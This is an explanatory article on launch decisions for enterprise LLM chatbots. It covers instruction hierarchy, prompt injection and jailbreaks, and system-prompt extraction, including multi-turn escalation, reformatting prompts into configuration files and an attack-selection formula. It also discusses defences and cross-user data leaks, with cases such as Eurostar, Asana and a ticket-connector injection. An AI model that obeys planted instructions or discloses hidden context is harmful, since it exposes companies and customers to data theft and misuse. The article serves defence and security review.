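# When an enterprise LLM chatbot is too unsafe to launch

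## What is an enterprise LLM chatbot, and what does a launch decision decide?

An enterprise LLM chatbot is a program that a company offers to its customers or staff and that uses a large language model (LLM) to write its replies. An LLM is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time. Companies use these chatbots to answer questions about products, deliveries and bills, and increasingly to carry out requests, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Companies rarely train the model themselves. They usually rent or download one, write instructions for it and connect it to their own records. Before real users get access, someone has to decide whether the whole system, including the model, its instructions and its connection to company records, is safe enough to launch.

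For example, an imaginary retailer might have a chatbot for customers who have signed in to its website. The chatbot uses the retailer's help pages to answer questions, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and pays refunds of up to £50.

### One message from browser to log

A customer types that she has moved and wants her parcel sent to her new address. Her browser sends the message to the retailer's server with a session cookie, a small token the retailer issued when she signed in. The server uses the cookie to identify her account. The model receives only the text that the server assembles, which doesn't include the cookie.

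That text begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. The retailer might use it to tell the model to speak for the shop, keep to orders and deliveries, and refund no more than £50. Next are descriptions of the available tools, with the fields the model must fill in to use each one. The conversation history follows. The model retains nothing between runs, so the server resends the history each time. Each message has a role: "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for the customer's words, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies, and "tool" for results from other software. The server may also search the help pages and add the passages that best match the question. The system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved passages and any stored memory make up the hidden context, which is everything the model reads that the user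 does not see.

The model now produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request that software do something outside the chat. Here it first calls a tool to look up the customer's order. The model has no connection to the order database, so it writes a short structured text with the tool's name and an order number, and the retailer's server either carries out the request or rejects it. The server adds the result to the conversation as a tool message and runs the model again. On this second run the model requests the change of address, and on the third it writes a confirmation. The server sends the confirmation to the browser and, if the developers have set this up, writes the whole sequence to an audit log, a protected record that investigators can use to reconstruct what the model read, answered and did, and for whom.

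### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the pieces that software splits text into. Special markers show where each role begins and ends, and the model learns what they mean during training. But the model processes a sentence from a help page in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt, and either can affect the output in the same way.

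Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it with parameterized queries, which send the command and the customer's input separately so that the database never executes the input. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by the software-security firm ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent, so every countermeasure reduces the probability of an attack without eliminating it.

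Better labels would not fully solve this, because the same text can be data in one setting and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that a tool returns to a model whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. Depending on the context, the email is either information or a directive to share the details. The retailer has the same problem with a delivery note that reads "leave it with the neighbour", which is data if the customer asks what is in the note and an instruction if she asks the chatbot to arrange delivery accordingly.

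Model makers have responded by training models to rank the sources of their instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* and found that training on examples of conflict worked far better than stating the ranking in a system message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI define the rule exactly in *IH-Challenge*. Their order runs from system (the model's provider) through developer (the company that builds the application) and user down to tool. The rule starts with all possible replies and goes down the order, at each step keeping only the replies that also satisfy the next source's instructions. If none of the remaining replies would satisfy them, the model ignores that source. If a customer asks the retailer's chatbot to answer in French, it does, because the developer's rules allow French replies. It does not grant her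 an £80 refund, because no reply can do so and stay within the £50 limit.

This kind of training helps a lot. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack a small model, GPT-5-Mini, and let them revise their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The figure fell to 7.1% when a second run of the model checked each reply for violations. The trained model had also reached a perfect score on a fixed set of prompt-injection attacks. The two results are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. Still, a launch team that had seen only the perfect score would have greatly overestimated the model's safety against people who made about fifty attempts per task.

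Models also differ widely in how they handle conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task against an instruction planted in a tool result in 69.6%. One of the simulated settings is a retail assistant, with the planted instruction in a product description. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, while one open model, Qwen 3 235B, resisted 5.4% of them. The averages also hide differences between rules. When users pushed against the system message, models kept to permitted topics 93.8% of the time but obeyed restrictions on which tools they could call only 71.0% of the time, and tool restrictions matter more for the retailer. The scenarios come from fixed templates, so even the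 perfect score measures resistance only to those texts, and an attacker who learns from each failure would be harder to resist.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a message's role itself determines which instruction a model follows. In its tests, several sources each give a different harmless instruction, such as how to capitalise the field names in a file, and code records which one the model follows. The tests kept the wording fixed and varied its place, role and label. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the 14 open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first between 23% and 63% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy less often when it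 was in the real system or developer role than when the same words were sent as a labelled user message. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict, so a developer reading the replies would seldom notice it. The tests used harmless instructions rather than safety rules and did not include the leading commercial models, so the figures do not carry over to every product. They are still a good reason for a company to test the ranking of roles on the model it will use.

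Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could send a customer's parcel to the wrong house. The ranking settles which text prevails in a conflict, and a request to change the address on an order conflicts with nothing in the retailer's system prompt. The model could therefore change the address on somebody else's order without breaking any of its rules.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

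Prompt injection is text that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes both kinds in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. In the direct example, an attacker gets a customer support chatbot to query private data and send emails. In the indirect example, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model leak the user's private conversation. Injection can also happen without an attacker. In another OWASP example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI, and an applicant's writing assistant follows it without the applicant's knowledge.

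A jailbreak is instead a user's attempt to get past the safety rules that keep a model from producing dangerous or abusive material in any application. The retailer's chatbot could withstand every jailbreak and still promise a customer free delivery for life, because no general safety rule forbids such a promise. Researchers define these terms differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "jailbreak" for a user who overrides safety instructions in the system message, and "prompt injection" only for tool results that override the user. Under those definitions, a test report could show no prompt injections without covering what customers can achieve by typing, so a company that buys a test should ask which attacks the tester counted.

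### Who is asking, and may they?

Authentication establishes who a person is, and authorization establishes whether that person may do a particular thing to a particular record. The retailer's sign-in page handles authentication. If a signed-in customer asks for details of her neighbour's order, the shop must refuse, even though it knows who she is.

An identity check uses ordinary code outside the model to verify who is asking and whether that person may take the requested action on a particular record. The check belongs in code because code gives the same result each time, however persuasive the conversation was. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic, and that a manipulated model does far less damage if it can reach only one record rather than the whole database. FusionAuth sells sign-in software, so Hayes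 has an interest in the matter, but his argument holds regardless. A system prompt instruction to show customers only their own orders is no substitute for this check. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, also reports advice that hidden context should not be the only control on authorization.

### What the decision settles

In a launch decision, a company decides whether to give real users access to a chatbot with a specific model, system prompt, set of tools and level of data access. A launch blocker is a defect that the company must fix before launch, unless it removes the affected function. It can fix other defects after launch. For example, if the retailer's chatbot gives last year's Christmas opening hours, staff can correct the help page while the service is running. But if the chatbot pays refunds without checking whose order it is, the retailer must fix the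 refund tool or launch without it.

Six failure conditions are the main candidates for a launch blocker:

- The chatbot reveals its system prompt, which shows outsiders the company's internal rules and any password or key that a developer left there.
- It exposes another user's data, and no later repair can take back an address that a stranger has read.
- Simple prompts steer it out of scope, so that it gives advice, makes a promise or calls a tool in ways the company never intended and may have to answer for.
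- It calls tools without identity checks, and one customer can redirect another's parcel or collect a refund on it.
- It lacks rate limits, so a single user or script can run up the company's bill, slow the service for everyone else or try an attack thousands of times.
- It lacks logs, and after a complaint nobody can establish what happened or whom else it affected.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the idea of approving such systems in advance. He told ReversingLabs that a reviewer can inspect and sign off conventional software because it is fixed, whereas an agent (a model that acts through tools) generates its behaviour afresh on every run, and nobody can approve behaviour that does not yet exist. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and adapting to them. He is right about the model's replies, which a test can only sample. However, identity checks, rate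 limits and logging are ordinary code that a reviewer can inspect before launch. The quick feedback he recommends also depends on having logs in place before the first failure.

### OWASP's list of 2026

The best-known ranking of these risks is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) published in August with contributions from hundreds of security practitioners.

| Place in 2026 | Risk | What it covers | Place in 2025 |
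|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential or personal data reaching people not entitled to it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or components from third parties | 3 |
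| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data or the model so as to distort its output | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that drives up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Credible but wrong output on which people or software act | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Disclosure of the system prompt and other text not meant for users | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
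| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search layer that supplies retrieved documents | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Five of the six failure conditions have a close counterpart here. The exception is missing logs, perhaps because they harm nobody until something else goes wrong.

Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, about 86%; the rest had too little detail. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting so that a single noisy year of data could move an entry when the data and the practitioners'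 views differed widely, but could not rewrite the list.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top by incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident record alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

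That may well be true, but the incident counts cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if people who report an injection file it under its result, such as leaked data, or if practitioners overrate the danger. The measurements by Guo and colleagues and McCauley and colleagues better support injection's first place, since they show directly that many models still fail to resist injection, some of them most of the time. Sensitive information disclosure needs no such argument, because the vote and the incident record agree on it. Both also supported the rise of excessive agency.

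The advice accompanying the list is to assume that injection will sometimes succeed. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, called in OWASP's September 2026 announcement for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. The list, as quoted by Invicti, describes the aim as a system in which "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". Without the refund and address tools, the retailer's chatbot could still be fooled into giving a customer a wrong answer, but it could not send her money or her parcel to anyone else.

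## Should a chatbot that reveals its system prompt be held back?

The case for delaying launch depends mostly on what the system prompt contains. Suppose a customer persuades the retailer's chatbot to print its prompt and learns the shop's rules for it, including the £50 refund limit. The shop may dislike that, but she has gained no money and seen nobody's address. If a developer had put the order database password in the same prompt, she could have read every customer's address. The case for delay also depends on how likely a leak is, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives a launch team good reason to plan for one.

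### How outsiders recover a prompt

The simplest way to extract a system prompt is to ask for it. The prompt is in the same stream of tokens as the conversation, so the model can repeat or summarise it like any other text unless its training or instructions lead it to refuse. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the requests with a program that uses 14 kinds of single message and 14 ways of spreading a request over several messages, such as starting with a small favour and building up. They ran it against 41 models from many providers, with up to 20 attempts on each. By their count, 33 models disclosed their instructions after a single request to describe them. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, did so only over several turns.

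The program chooses its next method with a formula that mathematicians use for choosing between slot machines with unknown odds:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the method's success rate, n is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The second term is a bonus for methods the program has seldom tried. After ten attempts, a method that worked in three of its five tries scores about 1.56. A method that failed on its only try scores 2.15, so the program tries it again. An attacker with such a program does not need to know in advance which method works on which model.

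A chatbot that refuses to reveal its system prompt can still leak it when asked to rewrite it in another format. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 system prompts that each contained something sensitive, such as a key, and kept the 46 whose contents the models protected when asked directly. A tester who only asked directly would therefore have recorded no leaks from these 46. When the researchers asked seven models to rewrite the same instructions in a common configuration-file format, the models leaked protected content in 53% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. With Morse code, the range was 0% to 20%. The researchers' explanation is that models learn to refuse requests that look like disclosure, while turning text into a configuration file looks like routine work. The figures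 include partial disclosures, because the researchers counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak.

An attacker can also infer the prompt without asking for it, by sending ordinary questions and having another model work out what instructions would produce the answers. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with several others on 150 system prompts running on GPT-4o. The two inference methods recovered 0.3% and 5% of a prompt's key terms, such as its tool names and rules, while simple direct requests recovered 17%. The paper's own method, which first recovers an outline and then questions the model about each part, recovered 31%. But when the researchers added an instruction not to reveal the prompt, direct requests became much less effective, while the two inference methods did no worse than before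 because they don't ask for the prompt.

In the same study, recovery became harder as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. If a company's prompt is long and detailed, an attacker may therefore recover the outline but miss many of the details.

Some websites expose the system prompt even if the model never reveals it in a reply. The ACTION AI Institute, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 20 chatbot plugins. Three of them, used by more than 500 websites, put the system prompt in the request that a visitor's browser sends. Anyone can read that request with the browser's built-in developer tools, so training the model would not prevent the exposure.

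### Verifying a recovered prompt

Most companies do not publish their prompts, so an outsider usually has nothing to compare a recovered text with. Zheng and colleagues compared the recovered texts with one another. They used a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity between embeddings, which is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. They averaged two scores, one for how well repeated attempts with the same method agreed and one for how well different methods agreed, and counted a prompt as recovered if the average reached 0.7. For GPT-5.2-Codex the two scores were 0.846 and 0.809, which average 0.828.

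The researchers report 100% success because all 41 models gave a consistent account of their instructions, but a consistent account can be false. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever method the program used. Only xAI's Grok gave its prompt word for word. For 68% of the models, the program recovered only a basic identity and general statements about being helpful and harmless. A model with no system prompt might well produce such statements from its training.

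The results are more convincing where there is an original to compare with the recovered text. xAI has published Grok's prompt, and the recovered text had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For a helper program inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the similarity was 0.94 to a text that others had obtained by reverse-engineering the software. For two other coding assistants with public prompts, the similarities were 0.87 and 0.67. In controlled tests, the consistency score also correlated closely with the true similarity (0.94). Agreement between attempts is therefore a fair sign of accuracy if the chatbot is known to have a detailed prompt, but a poor one otherwise.

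A launch team has an easier task because it has the original prompt, but it must still decide how many attempts to make. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain request produced text that scored about 0.80 for similarity to the original, however often they repeated it. Their program scored slightly lower with three attempts, but reached 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten. A team would therefore learn less from repeating one request a hundred times than from making ten varied attempts.

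### What defences achieve and cost

The easiest defence is to add a line to the system prompt forbidding disclosure. Zheng and colleagues compared this with a longer addition that describes the known kinds of attack and how to respond to each. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt's secrecy rule as explicit constraints that override any user request.

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, treated the defence as an optimisation problem. They add a short protective text, which they call a shield, to the end of the system prompt. A model proposes five shields, a program scores them, and the model sees the best ones with their scores and proposes five more, for up to ten rounds. The score to minimise is

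L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

L measures leakage. For each of 50 attacks, the program finds the longest sequence of words from the prompt that appears in the reply in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the prompt's length. If the prompt were "refund no more than £50" and the reply "never refund more than £50", four of the five words would match, giving 0.8. L is a smoothed version of the worst result among the 50. U measures usefulness by comparing answers to ordinary questions with and without the shield. If U fell to 0.88, the penalty would be 2. No reduction in leakage could offset that, so the search would drop that shield.

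| Defence | Tested by | Leakage without it | Leakage with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line forbidding disclosure | Zheng and colleagues | similarity 0.72 | similarity 0.68 |
| Description of known attacks | Zheng and colleagues | similarity 0.72 | similarity 0.59 |
| Stricter secrecy rule, against the configuration-file request | Sahu and colleagues | 53–91% | 7–61% |
| One line forbidding disclosure | Jawad and Brunel | 27–59% | 11–51% |
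| Filter blocking replies that repeat five consecutive words of the prompt | Jawad and Brunel | 27–59% | 3–18% |
| The same filter, when the attacker asks for a translation | Jawad and Brunel | 17–59% | 11–48% |
| Optimised shield | Jawad and Brunel | 27–59% | 4–8% |

The percentages are ranges across models. Those from Jawad and Brunel come from three small GPT models and 30 prompts for applications such as customer support. The similarities are averages over four leading models, and they need to be read carefully because two texts about the same kind of assistant are fairly similar even if neither derives from the other.

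A line forbidding disclosure helps a little on average, but with Claude Opus 4.5, similarity rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. The filter works well against copying but badly against translation, because a French version of the prompt contains no five consecutive words of the English one. The shield did best, and Jawad and Brunel found almost no loss of usefulness. It requires work before launch, since testing five shields against 50 attacks in each of ten rounds takes 2,500 attack messages for one system prompt, plus the ordinary questions. Jawad and Brunel did not test attacks spread over several turns, which is how Zheng and colleagues got results from the most resistant models. Sahu and colleagues did not measure whether their stricter wording made the models less useful.

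Even an 8% attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) is less reassuring than it looks, because such a rate means little without the number of tries allowed. The test suite behind it has 59 attacks. If each had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵⁹). The successes probably cluster on the same few prompts, which would make the true figure lower, but an attacker needs only one success and can try as often as the company allows.

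None of these defences justifies leaving a key in the prompt. Sahu and colleagues print an example that contains a key both before and after the rewriting. Deleting the key would have protected it against every attack in the study.

### The Eurostar chatbot

A dispute over Eurostar's chatbot shows how widely experts can differ about a leaked system prompt. The cross-Channel train operator uses the chatbot for general enquiries on its website, and in 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in it.

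The best-documented flaw in Eurostar's chatbot concerns the conversation history. Hackaday's *Great Trains, Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) reports that the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every new message. The server had a guardrail to stop unsuitable messages before they reached the model, but it properly checked only the most recent ones, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. A visitor could therefore rewrite an earlier message on his own computer, add a harmless new one and have the model read both. The ACTION AI Institute found the same failure to verify the history in eight of the 20 plugins it examined.

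Pen Test Partners also got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Their third finding was that the website rendered any HTML, the code that makes up web pages, in the model's replies. They showed this only in their own browser, but in another customer's browser such code might be used to steal a signed-in session. Finally, the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages, so one person might have been able to open or alter another's conversation. The firm did not test this because it would have meant trying to reach other people's chats.

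The firm first reported the problems through Eurostar's disclosure process in mid-June 2025. After receiving no response, it followed up by email and then through LinkedIn, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The firm published its findings in December. Eurostar had dealt with the weaknesses by then, according to Willing (2025) in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* includes Eurostar's reply that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts or internal platforms and that all customer information was behind a login.

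A developer who works on an open-source tool for testing chatbots publicly objected that most of these findings were not vulnerabilities. In his view, a vulnerability must cross a security boundary, such as by exposing someone else's data, or cause demonstrated harm, such as an unauthorised refund. He argued that getting past the guardrail of a help chatbot without tools only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, which is possible with any language model, and that the leaked prompt gave an attacker nothing useful. He accepted that the HTML flaw was a real web bug, but rated it low severity as long as it affected only the person exploiting it. He has a professional stake in which findings count as vulnerabilities, but his argument can be checked against the findings.

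He is right about the system prompt if Eurostar's account of the connections is correct. His argument about the identifiers is weaker, at least for a launch decision. An outside researcher's published report should not claim access to another person's chat without demonstrating it. But Eurostar can create two test accounts and try to open one's conversation from the other, and until it does, it won't know whether the flaw is trivial or serious. Pen Test Partners also warned that such weaknesses would matter more if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to bookings or accounts, so a low severity rating based on the lack of those connections would no longer hold once Eurostar added them.

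### How much a leaked prompt helps an attacker

Jawad and Brunel value the system prompt as intellectual property. A company that rents the same model as its competitors may have little else to distinguish its product, and people already trade good prompts on online marketplaces. Zheng and colleagues see a greater danger in how attackers can use a leaked prompt. If the prompt allows detailed answers in an educational setting, attackers can claim to be teachers. If it lists the topics a filter looks for, they can avoid mentioning them. Tool descriptions reveal the tools' names and the fields they accept, so attackers can target their requests instead of guessing.

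Some developers publish their system prompts. xAI has put Grok's on GitHub, and Anthropic publishes those of its Claude apps. A retailer cannot simply follow their example, because the value of Grok and Claude lies mainly in the models, whereas a small company's prompt may be most of what it built. But a competitor who copies a prompt harms the company, not its customers, so management can weigh that loss against the cost of delaying the launch, as it would with any other trade secret.

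The claim that a leak helps later attacks concerns customers more directly. Li and colleagues tested it by using prompt injection to try to make a chatbot print a set phrase. They succeeded 13.33% of the time without knowing the system prompt and 76.67% of the time with the text they had recovered. However, the wording of the attack also changed. The first version bluntly told the model to ignore its instructions, while the second asked for the phrase as a simple acknowledgement and then gave the recovered text.

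The other methods in the same experiment suggest that the new wording caused much of the increase in success. The inference method that recovered only 0.3% of the real prompt's key terms still raised success to 40.67%. Better recoveries mostly brought higher success, so knowledge of the prompt may well account for part of the remaining gain. To find out how much, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of the recovered text while keeping the wording fixed.

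OWASP's lists have moved towards treating the leak as one step in a larger attack. The 2026 edition renamed System Prompt Leakage as Hidden Context Exposure and widened the entry to cover all hidden context, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. According to Invicti, the new entry treats exposure as an amplifier of other risks because it makes injections more precise and shows an attacker which tools to target. The severity of an exposure ranges from informational, where the leak reveals nothing an attacker can use, to critical, where it leads to mass disclosure of data or lets the attacker run their own code on the company's systems. The entry advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and that its contents "should not be considered a secret".

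The training company SecureFlag describes leaks of varying severity in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*. In one example, an attacker learns only the names and fields of the tools, which discloses no password and breaks no rule by itself. In another, a support chatbot's prompt says that customers with a particular tier code go to a premium service, so an attacker who reads the code can pose as a premium customer. In a third, the prompt contains a key to an outside service, and the attacker uses it directly.

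### The publication test

OWASP's advice leads to a simple test, in which the launch team assumes that the whole hidden context will be published and considers what harm would follow. The team doesn't need to estimate the chance of a leak, because every defence in the studies above left some leakage and a company cannot take back a leaked prompt. The leak is a launch blocker if it would expose a working credential or personal data, or let users bypass a rule about who may see or do what. Anyone who holds a credential can use it, and the disclosure of personal data is itself the harm. An access rule fails if it depends on people not knowing something, as with the premium tier code.

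Three invented prompts for the retailer show where the line falls.

> **Harmless.** "You help customers of the shop with orders and deliveries. Be brief and polite. Refund no more than £50 per order."

Customers who see the prompt will learn the refund limit, and some will ask for the full £50. If the refund tool also enforces the limit and checks whose order it is, they can't get more than £50 or a refund on someone else's order. The chatbot can then launch even if it reveals this prompt to anyone who asks.

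This system prompt would be embarrassing to reveal: "If a parcel is late, apologise but do not mention compensation. Offer a £5 voucher only if the customer says she will use another shop."

A newspaper might print this, and customers would quickly learn what to say. The shop would lose some goodwill and some £5 vouchers. Management may well want to rewrite the prompt, and should ask whether it wants to treat customers this way. But the leak doesn't give strangers access to anyone's account, so it does not justify holding back the launch on security grounds.

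> **Containing a key.** "To look up an order, contact the order service with the key SAMPLE-KEY-0417."

If the key in the system prompt works from outside the shop's network, anyone who reads it can query the order service without the chatbot. This blocks the launch, even if testers never extracted the prompt. The retailer's server should hold the key instead and add it when carrying out the tool call, so that the model never receives it. The team should also replace the old key, because copies may remain in test records.

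The test is to read everything the server sends to the model, including the tool descriptions, which developers may overlook because they write them separately. This takes no skill in attacking models, but extraction attempts are still useful for finding text that the team did not know was there.

Taken literally, the test would be too strict for a chatbot that looks up orders. When a customer asks about her parcel, her address enters the hidden context. Publishing that context would disclose personal data, but she is entitled to see her own address. The team should therefore imagine publishing only the system prompt and tool descriptions, which are the same in every conversation, and showing the retrieved passages, tool results and stored memory only to the customer in whose conversation they appear. If a search of the help pages can also return a staff note about another customer, the chatbot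 fails the test.

Filter rules are the hardest to classify. A list of forbidden words is much less effective once people can read it. If the filter only keeps the chatbot from discussing competitors, the loss is small and the launch can go ahead. But if nothing else stops the chatbot from showing one customer another's order, the filter is serving as an access rule, and the launch has to wait until code outside the model controls access.

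A prompt can pass the test even if its access rules do not work. For example, an instruction to show customers only their own orders passes because it does not depend on secrecy, but it cannot replace an identity check.

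## How does one user's data reach someone else, and should one instance stop a launch?

The retailer's chatbot can reveal a stranger's address if the server gives the model another customer's order. This is a cross-user leak, the disclosure of one user's or client company's data to someone not entitled to it. It can start in any part of the system that holds data for more than one person, and each part needs its own fix. Tools that fetch another customer's record are an obvious source, but several large companies have missed less obvious ones.

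### Conversations, caches and memory

The server stores each conversation under a number, which the browser sends back when the customer writes again. If the server opens any conversation that matches the number, a customer can read someone else's chat by changing it. Eurostar's chatbot accepted made-up numbers, although nobody showed that this opened another person's conversation. To fix the flaw, the server code that loads a conversation should check that it belongs to the account behind the session cookie. Long random numbers are harder to guess, but the server still needs this check because they can appear in a shared link or a screenshot.

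In March 2023, a caching fault made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations. A cache is a temporary store that saves a program from fetching the same data again. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the company's servers reached the cache through a pool of shared connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the server accepted it, even if it belonged to another user. The bug was in an open-source library, and it became a serious problem when a change to OpenAI's own server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

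The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but no full card numbers. OpenAI reported no misuse and believed very few people's data had reached someone else. It took ChatGPT offline, had the library patched and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check is a more useful lesson for other companies than the patch because it catches mix-ups whatever their cause.

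A chatbot may also cache whole answers to avoid running the model again. If the retailer's server stores the answer to "Where is my parcel?" under the wording of the question alone, the next customer who asks will get the first customer's address. Some caches reuse an answer when the new question has a similar embedding, so this can happen even if the wording differs. The server should either cache only answers without personal data, such as the returns policy, or store each answer under both the customer's account and the question.

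Stored memory can cause the same mix-up weeks later. If a customer mentions that she is deaf and wants drivers to text her, a chatbot with memory saves this and adds it to the hidden context of her next conversation. The server must file the note under her account and identify that account from the session cookie, because a stranger can easily type her name or email address into the chat. Memory that all customers share is even riskier. A note saved there as a general lesson, such as "the customer at 14 Mill Lane is never in before six", would reveal one customer's habits to everyone.

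### Document search and client companies

Document search can expose documents that permissions otherwise protect, because the software copies their text into a searchable index. If the retailer indexes its staff notes along with its help pages, a customer's question may bring up a note about another customer, even though she could never open the original. The index therefore needs a copy of each document's permissions, and the search code must filter out text the user isn't allowed to read before passing results to the model. The company also has to keep those permissions up to date, or an employee who changes departments can still read her old team's files through the chatbot.

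Data can leak even when the person asking is allowed to read everything the search returns. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an attack that the security company Cato Networks demonstrated on a connector from Atlassian, which makes software for handling support tickets. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks an AI assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The attack relies on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. A company can block this attack by not letting the assistant write to tickets that outsiders can see.

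Business software often serves many client companies from one installation, so the code must keep each client's data separate. Asana, which makes project management software, failed to do this in a connector it released on 1 May 2025. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. On 4 June, Asana discovered that connector users might have been able to see other companies' data. The bug had apparently been there since the release, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers and that the data at risk included discussions and uploaded files.

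Asana's notice to customers mentioned only a bug in its code. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), editor Lee Neely blamed incomplete access control, which let users see the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers. If he is right, the server checked what type of item a user could open but not which customer it belonged to. A safer design has the database restrict every query to one customer, so that if a programmer forgets the check in a new connector, the query returns no results instead of another company's files.

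There is no sign that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another company's data, but a user might not have noticed if their AI assistant had mixed a stranger's tasks into a summary. Asana took the connector offline, corrected the code and reset all connections, so each client had to reconnect by hand. It also asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anything that was not theirs.

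### Training on past chats

A company can also leak data by training a model on its customers' conversations. If the retailer fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on old support chats, the model may memorise some passages and could repeat them to other customers. A permission check cannot prevent this, because the model does not store each customer's data as a separate record. Reliably removing one address may require retraining the model without it.

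The retailer therefore has to fix the problem before training. It can remove personal details from the chats, though automatic removal tends to miss some, or avoid training on chats altogether. If it only wants a friendlier tone, training on invented conversations is enough. A company that rents its model should also check whether the contract lets the provider train on its customers' messages.

### Replies that browsers run and data that slips out

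A website that treats code in a chatbot's reply as part of the page, as Eurostar's did, can also put support staff at risk. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (August 2025) describes this flaw in Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena. The researchers used a single message to get Lena to include code in a reply, and Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. If an attacker did this and then asked for a human, the support agent's browser would open the conversation, run the code and send the agent's session cookie to the attacker.

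According to Cybernews, an attacker could have used that cookie to sign in as the agent and read other customers' active chats, and possibly their past ones. Cybernews reports no misuse by criminals. Lenovo said it had fixed the flaw and that the researchers' private warning had let it do so without putting customers at risk.

Cybernews called the flaw critical, but a similar one in another chatbot was rated medium. *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a commercial chatbot that let attackers put code into emailed transcripts, and scores its severity at 5.3 out of 10. Such base scores don't account for what a stolen session would expose at a particular company. A support agent's session may give access to thousands of customers' chats, so the retailer should judge the flaw by what its own agents can see.

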